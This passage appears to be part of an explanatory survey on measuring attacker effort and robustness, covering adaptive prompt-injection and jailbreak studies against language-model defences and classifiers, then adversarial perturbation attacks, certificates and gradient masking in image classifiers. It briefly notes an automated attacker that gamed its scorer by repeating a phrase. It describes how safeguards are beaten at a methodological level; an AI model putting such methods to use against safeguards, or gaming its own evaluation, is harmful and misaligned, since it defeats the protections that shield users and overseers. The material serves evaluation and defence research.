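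- *Money* puts everything on one scale, but prices change, and prize money is not the same as the cost of the work. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes to more than 500 people, most of whom presumably won nothing.

It is hard to compare the effort of people and programs using any single unit. Nasr and colleagues point out that a program may need far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner.

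### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat the particular defence. Researchers also call any attack that reacts to the target's replies "adaptive". This is a weaker condition, since a standard attack program may revise its prompts after every refusal even if its user hasn't considered how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues object both to testing with fixed lists of old attacks and to running standard programs on small budgets without adapting them to the defence.

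They tested 12 published defences of four types.

- *Prompting.* Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised instruction to refuse harmful requests.
- *Training.* The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
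- *Secret checks.* Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to see whether untrusted text has changed what the model does.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposed inputs, scored the results, kept the best and tried again. The gradient attack, used only on RPO, needed access to the model's internals. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model with no safety training ran 32 sessions of five tries each for every goal, and the researchers updated its weights according to its scores. The search attack used one language model to rewrite earlier candidates and another to score the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth kind of attacker was people, who competed on 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know whether a defence was running.

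Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker may exploit the scoring instead of the defence. For example, one attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it.

The table shows results for seven defences on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The static test used AgentDojo's fixed attack template, and the adaptive test used the search attack.

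| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

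The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows the original results for RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ only as bars in a chart. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack reached 98% and the gradient attack 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Nasr and colleagues report success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

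The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest example of a static test missing a vulnerability. The fixed attack never worked on that model, even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who ran the static test before and after adding any of these defences would have measured a 0% attack success rate both times.

The fair baseline for a defence is the same model without it, under the same attack. Spotlighting barely helped Gemini, lowering the attack success rate from 100% to 99%. PIGuard lowered it to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. That 28-point drop is large for 80 scenarios, but each scenario got only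 one search, and results vary considerably between searches. The researchers expect that running several searches in parallel would also raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini.

The search often succeeded quickly. Counting only successful searches, the median on Gemini was 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 73.5 queries, but fewer than half of the searches succeeded, so the median over all scenarios was more than 800 queries.

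#### People against programs

Both people and the search attack tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because it compares the best result from up to several hundred participants with the result of a single search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Some of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas.

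The competition also shows why success per submission is a poor measure when attackers learn as they go. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack. Participants may have reused what they learned on the undefended version, or more skilled people may have attacked the defended one. Either way, the rate depends on who took part and what they already knew, as well as on the defence.

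#### What the study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. They gave the attackers large resources and often details of the defence, which suits a worst-case test but doesn't show how much effort an outsider would need. They also don't report the total time they spent designing the attacks. In one comparison, against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, knowing the defence raised the search attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

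The study also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, but because the study didn't test them, it doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

### Attempt budgets for automated attackers

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker gets more rounds. A language model attacked an agent for up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker could see all earlier replies, but the agent started every round with no memory, so only the attacker could learn. The success rate rose from 0% to 1% counting only the first round to between 8.3% and 19.0% counting all 15.

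Some of the increase comes from repeated attempts alone, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. A tester could separate this effect from learning by giving the same attacker 15 fresh starts without showing it any replies. In follow-up tests in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the choice of history and session state affected the results.

Using three different attacker models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best single attacker. Three attackers make more attempts than one, so a fair comparison would give the single attacker the same total budget. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

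#### When successes arrive

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models agreed that it had worked. One attack, a tree search called TAP, generates several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising ones and repeats this for up to three steps. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% with the later Fable 5.1.

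Static disguises, such as encodings and fixed role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Comparing these rates with TAP's exaggerates the advantage of adaptive search, because a TAP "attempt" is an entire search and a static attempt is a single prompt. Franco tried six disguises on each goal, so the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 cover at most 1.0% of goals and the 17 on Fable 5 at most 0.2%. Measured by goal, TAP still succeeded at least eight times as often on Opus 4.8, compared with fifty times in the raw rates.

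Feedback wasn't always necessary. In another attack, a model rewrote each request to be more persuasive without seeing any of the target's replies. It reached 0.4% of goals on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1, where its result was close to TAP's. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

About half of TAP's successes came in the first step, 247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These totals don't match the 393 and 685 confirmed successes, so the shares are approximate. Franco concludes that further steps help the attacker little. That is probably right for this attack, but early successes don't show that the attacker stopped learning, because it would achieve the easy goals first even if it were still learning. A three-step limit is also too short to show a late breakthrough like the one against Data Sentinel. Nasr and colleagues,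 who allowed 800 queries, found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

Harder targets can take more attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 attempts at each of 50 goals. The table shows the share of goals for which the attacker got a nearly complete harmful answer.

| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
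| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |

With ten attempts, gpt-oss-120B looks much safer than the other three models, but most of that advantage is gone by 100 attempts. A tester who measured only at 100 would see hardly any difference between the four.

Results under a stricter criterion, which requires a fully detailed harmful answer, hint that the attacker learns as it goes. On gpt-oss-120B, it reached 28% of goals within 10 attempts, 46% within 50 and 72% within 100. It reached nine more goals between attempts 11 and 50, and another 13 between attempts 51 and 100. The average chance per attempt of reaching a remaining goal rose from about 0.7% to 1.3% between these two periods. If the attacker were only making repeated draws without learning, that chance would fall or stay level, although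 these 22 goals are too few to rule out chance. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues say that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit, which doesn't fit these figures.

#### Why one discounted number isn't enough

The cost-discounted score that Menon and Cheng proposed in October 2026 reduces the credit for each success by up to a fifth, depending on how many extra calls the attack needed. Very different attacks can get the same score. An attack that reaches 50% of goals on the first call scores 0.50, and so does one that reaches 62.5% but always needs the last permitted call. The second is the bigger threat unless the operator can block users after a few suspicious requests, in which case the first is.

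The ranking also depends on how heavily the score penalises extra calls. On the Zephyr model, PAIR achieved 60% of goals and a one-step persuasion attack achieved 60.8%, but the maximum penalty of a fifth lowers PAIR's score to 48%. With a maximum penalty of a tenth, PAIR would score 54%. The experiment does not show which penalty is right.

Menon and Cheng recommend also reporting the ordinary success rate. Comparing it with the discounted rate shows the size of the discount, but not when the successes came. Success rates at several budgets show the timing directly, without a penalty. Menon and Cheng also cite *Risk Under Pressure*, in which Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the attacker's computation and plot risk against it.

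### Timing expert attackers

The simplest measure of a human expert's effort is time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. An attack counted as universal if it made the model comply with a high share of the harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first model and over seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The measure doesn't cover whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

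In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing that attack, while the seven hours include developing a new one, so the ratio partly reflects the difference between using a known technique and inventing one. The improvement is still real, because a model that resists every known attack forces the attacker to invent a new one. But if someone published the second technique, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

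The testers' skill also changes. Davies says the team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If the testers were more skilled by the time they tested the second model, the 40-fold ratio understates how much the safeguards improved.

Each model also has only one recorded time, so we can't tell how much a second expert's result would have differed. Other timings from the UK AI Security Institute varied with the model and the topic. On one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute says it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then, so the models in these comparisons differ in how long a jailbreak took.

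### What "no universal jailbreak in N hours" means

Newer hour counts came with the launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but they measure time spent without success. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported the same outcome after "thousands of hours" of testing by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. The two totals probably cover different exercises. The 1,000 hours could be either the participants' combined working time or calendar time, which would be about six weeks.

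Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per working hour. The chance of finding none in $N$ working hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$, which falls below 5% only if $\lambda$ is greater than about $3/N$. A thousand working hours without a success therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, an average of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. After a public launch, a thousand people can put in 333 hours of work in 20 minutes.

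The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful when attackers learn. If a jailbreak takes an expert 40 hours of continuous work, 25 experts who each spend 40 hours may all find it, while none of a thousand people who each spend one hour will, even though both groups spend 1,000 hours in total. The total is much more informative if the developer also reports how many people took part, how skilled they were and how long each worked.

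#### The break claimed after launch

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method using several agents and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

Anthropic disputed the claim. It said that Pliny had only got past the model's conversational refusals, not the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious harms. It also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained general information already available to the public. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so anyone who tests it needs to record which model wrote each answer.

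The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Getting a model to answer after it has refused is an ordinary jailbreak, and Anthropic acknowledged that nearly all language models have this weakness. Before release, the testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak that defeats the classifiers. The screenshots aren't evidence of one, so they don't refute the bounty's result. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and SecurityWeek cites no independent check of the answers. A criterion published in advance and an outside judge would have made the dispute easier to settle.

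#### Smaller breaks

A model can have many narrower jailbreaks even if it has no universal one. 0DIN, a security company that collects jailbreaks, says that 11 techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, and the count doesn't show how harmful the answers were. If the claim is correct, the attacker needed almost no development time for those 11. Franco's tree search later reached 393 goals on Fable 5, about 5% of those tried, without any human expert directing it.

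A narrow bypass can also have large consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers who got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results and classed the bypass as minor. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

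Anthropic said that, as of June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. In September, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Severity is a different criterion because it also depends on how much the attacker gains and how easy the technique is to find and use. A universal jailbreak that was hard to find might not be rated critical, so the two statements don't show whether Fable 5.1 is harder to break.

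## Measuring sensitivity to small changes in images and other numeric inputs

Testers can measure an attacker's effort in attempts and hours. With an image, they can also measure how much the attacker has to change it. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so a change to it is a list of differences, and the tester needs a rule for combining those differences into one number that gives the size of the change.

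### Three sizes for the same change

Most tests use one of three rules, called *norms*. For a change $\delta$:

- The *L0 norm* is the number of values that differ from the original.
- The *L2 norm* is the straight-line distance between the two images, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.
- The *L∞ norm* is the largest change to any single value.

For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.3 and darkens the third by 0.4. Another brightens all four by 0.25.

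| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A large change to a few pixels and a small change to every pixel can have the same L2 norm, but the first is smaller in L0 and the second in L∞. A limit on L0 therefore lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, as a sticker would, while a limit on L∞ allows a faint pattern over the whole picture.

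Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image. A common budget is an L∞ norm of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Changing every number by eight steps gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, well over the common L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that L2 budget could change a single number by half its range, which is more than the L∞ budget allows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a change with an L2 norm of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.

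Papers also report L2 distances on different scales. For example, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of 0.06 per pixel on handwritten digits, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.7 for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels.

### Accuracy at a budget, and the distance to failure

With a norm chosen, the tester can fix a budget $\epsilon$ and ask how many images the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change up to that size. The result is the *robust accuracy* at $\epsilon$. The alternative is to find, for each image, the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

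$$d(x)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : f(x+\delta)\neq y\},$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, describe both kinds of measurement and recommend the mean or median distance as the best single number when the attack has no size limit.

The distances contain more information because they give the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the distances for ten images are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The zero belongs to an image the model already gets wrong. The robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is greater than $\epsilon$.

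| Budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

This is a survival curve like the one for attempts, with distance in place of the attempt number. The area under it is the mean distance, here 0.63. A tester who ran the attack only at a budget of 0.5 would learn that five images survived, but not whether the attack would succeed on them at 0.6 or only at 6. For attacks that work only at a fixed budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest getting the curve with a binary search on each image, raising the budget when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds.

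A single budget is still the right way to test a specific claim. If a developer says that a model withstands L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that needs a change of 1.6 doesn't refute the claim. The report should also state how it scores images that the model misclassifies before the attack, since some papers count any change of label as a success, even if the model's original label was wrong.

### Searching for the change with gradients

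The standard way to look for a harmful change is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It uses the model's *loss*, a number that is high when the model classifies the image badly, and looks for a change that raises it. Each step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$, the projection, moves the result to the nearest image within the budget. For an L∞ budget the procedure is as follows.

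1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
5. Check the label, and repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

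A classifier with two pixels is simple enough to check by hand. Let its score be

$$s(x)=3x_1-4x_2-0.1,$$

and let it answer "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image $(0.6,\,0.3)$ has a score of 0.5, so the answer is "cat". For a linear classifier like this one, the exact L2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, $0.5/\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=0.1$. In the L∞ norm, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, $0.5/(3+4)\approx0.071$.

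With an L∞ budget of 0.08 and a step size of 0.05, PGD lowers the cat score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. The first step gives $(0.55,\,0.35)$ and a score of 0.15, so the label is still "cat". A second step would lead to $(0.50,\,0.40)$, but each pixel would then be 0.10 from its starting value, so the projection sets them back to $(0.52,\,0.38)$. The score is now −0.06 and the label is "dog". With a budget of 0.07, the attack would stop at $(0.53,\,0.37)$, where the score is 0.01, and further steps would not lower it. Both results agree with the exact distance of 0.071.

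Real images have far more pixels, and tiny changes across them add up. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.1, changing every input value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by about 9.6. Changing a single input value from black to white shifts it by only 0.1.

In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so the attack needs many small steps and may still end up at a point where no small step helps. There is also no simple formula for the true distance.

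### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change. If it finds a harmful change of size 0.9, the smallest is at most 0.9. Robust accuracy measured by attack can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might succeed where this one found nothing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of the field, describes such scores as potentially loose bounds in the wrong direction and adds that computing the exact answer is NP-hard in general.

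A *certificate* gives the missing lower bound, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. *Randomised smoothing*, the method of Cohen and colleagues, produces one for a classifier of any size by changing how it makes its decision. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each, and gives the most common answer. If the top label has probability at least $p_A$ under this noise and every other label at most $p_B$, then no change with an L2 norm below

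$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice Cohen and colleagues set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and at least 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$, the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. If the share were 99%, the radius would be 1.16.

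The proof shows that the worst network consistent with the observed 90% is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this network, moving the image a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers the probability of "cat" from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. A change of 0.4 lowers it from 90% to about 68%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The certificate therefore equals the true distance to the boundary when the classifier is linear. In the two-pixel example, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ leaves the label unchanged 84.1% of the time, so the certificate is $0.1\times1.00=0.1$.

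The tester can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which lowers accuracy. They got these results on ImageNet, a test set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best noise level for each radius.

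| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

The best noise level changes with the radius, so the robustness curves of these classifiers cross, and comparing them at one radius could favor a model that is worse at another. The certificates cover only L2 changes to the tested images, and they apply only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

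Together, an attack and a certificate can narrow a model's true accuracy under attack to a small range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a digit classifier whose developers had proved that it kept at least 93.32% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is between those two numbers. Few results are that precise, because for most large models there is a wide gap between the accuracy measured under attack and the accuracy anyone can prove.

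### When the attack fails but the model is still weak

In *gradient masking*, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the changes that fool the model. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, but a larger change can still fool the model.

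Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three causes: operations such as rounding make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, random processing of the image makes the gradient differ between runs, and very long computations make the gradient vanish or explode.

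An attacker can work around each of these causes. They can run the rounding step as normal but compute the gradient as if the step weren't there, average the gradient over many random draws, or rewrite the problem to avoid the long computation. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had chosen. Four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy when tested without additional *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked images. One of the two defences that didn't mask gradients, a version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

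Rounding can also cause masking by accident. PGD often uses the *cross-entropy* loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the right label approaches 100%. If the right label's score leads by 10, the probability left for the other labels is about 0.00005. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the lead to 100 and makes that probability so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The scaled model gives the same answer as the original for every image, but PGD works only on the original. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, which had 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better.

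An attack can also fail because it stops too soon. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually need up to 100 or 1,000 steps at an L∞ budget of 8/255, but one case took a million. They see little reason to test with only 100 steps, since few real attackers could run 100 but not 1,000. A search from the original image may also get stuck where one from a random point nearby would succeed, so they recommend at least ten random starts. They warn against using only the one-step version of the attack, which its inventors never meant as a serious test.

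Both papers list results that should make a tester suspicious, because a working attack could not produce them.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| A larger budget brings no more successes | Every change that fits the small budget also fits the large one |
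| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | An attacker who has gradients is free to ignore them |
| Random changes succeed where PGD found nothing | Harmful changes were there and PGD missed them |
| Doubling the number of steps brings more successes | The search stopped too early |

The unlimited-budget check takes little effort, and its result is hard to dispute. An L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so any report of better-than-chance accuracy at that budget must be wrong. For the random check, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more samples within the budget. Carlini and colleagues say that completely ineffective defences could pass every check on their list. They want testers to study how each defence works and design an attack for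 it, as Nasr and colleagues later did for language models.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built *AutoAttack* with no settings for the tester to choose, to prevent the most common mistakes in testing. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as having failed on that image if any attack succeeds.

- One is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point so far.
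- Another version of PGD replaces the cross-entropy loss with a ratio of differences between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, which avoids the rounding problem.
- FAB looks for the smallest harmful change instead of the highest loss.
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients, makes up to 5,000 queries and can catch models that mask them.

The researchers ran it on 49 published models that don't use randomness. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 random starts in their own test.

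The results also show that one attack isn't enough to measure robustness. One model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the other. Another had 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy under the four attacks separately, but it classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four, because different attacks succeeded on different images. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined the parts of known attacks into 576 variants. No variant was best in every case, and the ranking depended on the data, the norm and whether the model had undergone adversarial training.

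RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It mostly covers robustness measured by attacks rather than proved by certificates, and its maintainers invite stronger attacks on the models it lists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the leading model on each of the four tests as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

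| Test and budget | Leader under attack | Leader, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Defences have improved considerably since Croce and Hein's 2020 study, in which the best model had 59.53% robust accuracy on the first test. But a change that most people would barely notice still defeats the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of images. All four leaders are versions of a 2024 method called MeanSparse, and the leaderboard had no newer model. The scores may have stopped rising because progress slowed or because researchers stopped submitting models. Stronger models published elsewhere would not appear on the leaderboard.

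The last two columns show the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models when nobody is attacking. Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) weighs the accuracy gained on attacked inputs against the accuracy lost on the rest. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacks, hardening a model pays when

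$$q>\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost}+\text{benefit}}.$$

Suppose attacks reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0%. Replacing the best ordinary model with the leader on the first test lowers accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 75.28 points on attacked ones, so the replacement makes fewer errors overall if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. On ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does a hundred times more damage than an ordinary mistake, the replacement is worthwhile at much lower attack rates.

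### Why random noise is a different test

The digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked was far more accurate on images with strong random noise than on images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes. For a linear classifier, a change of length $r$ aimed straight at the decision boundary moves the image the full distance $r$ towards it. Random noise of the same length is spread across all directions, so in an image with $n$ values it typically moves the image only $r/\sqrt{n}$ towards or away from the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise has to be about 55 times as long as the chosen change to have a similar effect.

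Randomised smoothing depends on this difference. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on an ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 values, typically has an L2 norm of 194. The largest change the method can certify at that noise level is about 1.9.

Random tests are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker may be able to find it directly. Noise tests are still better for measuring how a system handles a dusty lens or a poor connection, where nobody is deliberately choosing the worst case.

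### Do small norms represent real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep a change too small for anyone to notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to evade the copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to get through too and will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can design a picture from scratch rather than alter an existing one. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs.

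They also argue that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is almost invisible but counts as a large change in any of the usual norms. In a pattern of alternating black and white columns, the shift changes every pixel by the maximum amount. Two altered images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may make only a change that is small under a norm.

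Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the critique, replied the following year. They accept that small-norm tests are highly limited and don't match real threats well. They defend the tests because the rules are precise enough for researchers to prove each other wrong, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. They also give reasons for the tests that are unrelated to attackers, such as estimating worst-case reliability or comparing machine vision with human vision.

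Failing a test with small changes shows that a model is vulnerable when the attacker controls every pixel, for instance by uploading a file. It is weaker evidence for a camera in the street, because an attacker may be unable to produce the exact faint pattern that the test found. Both sides agree that passing the test is even weaker evidence that the model can resist other attacks.

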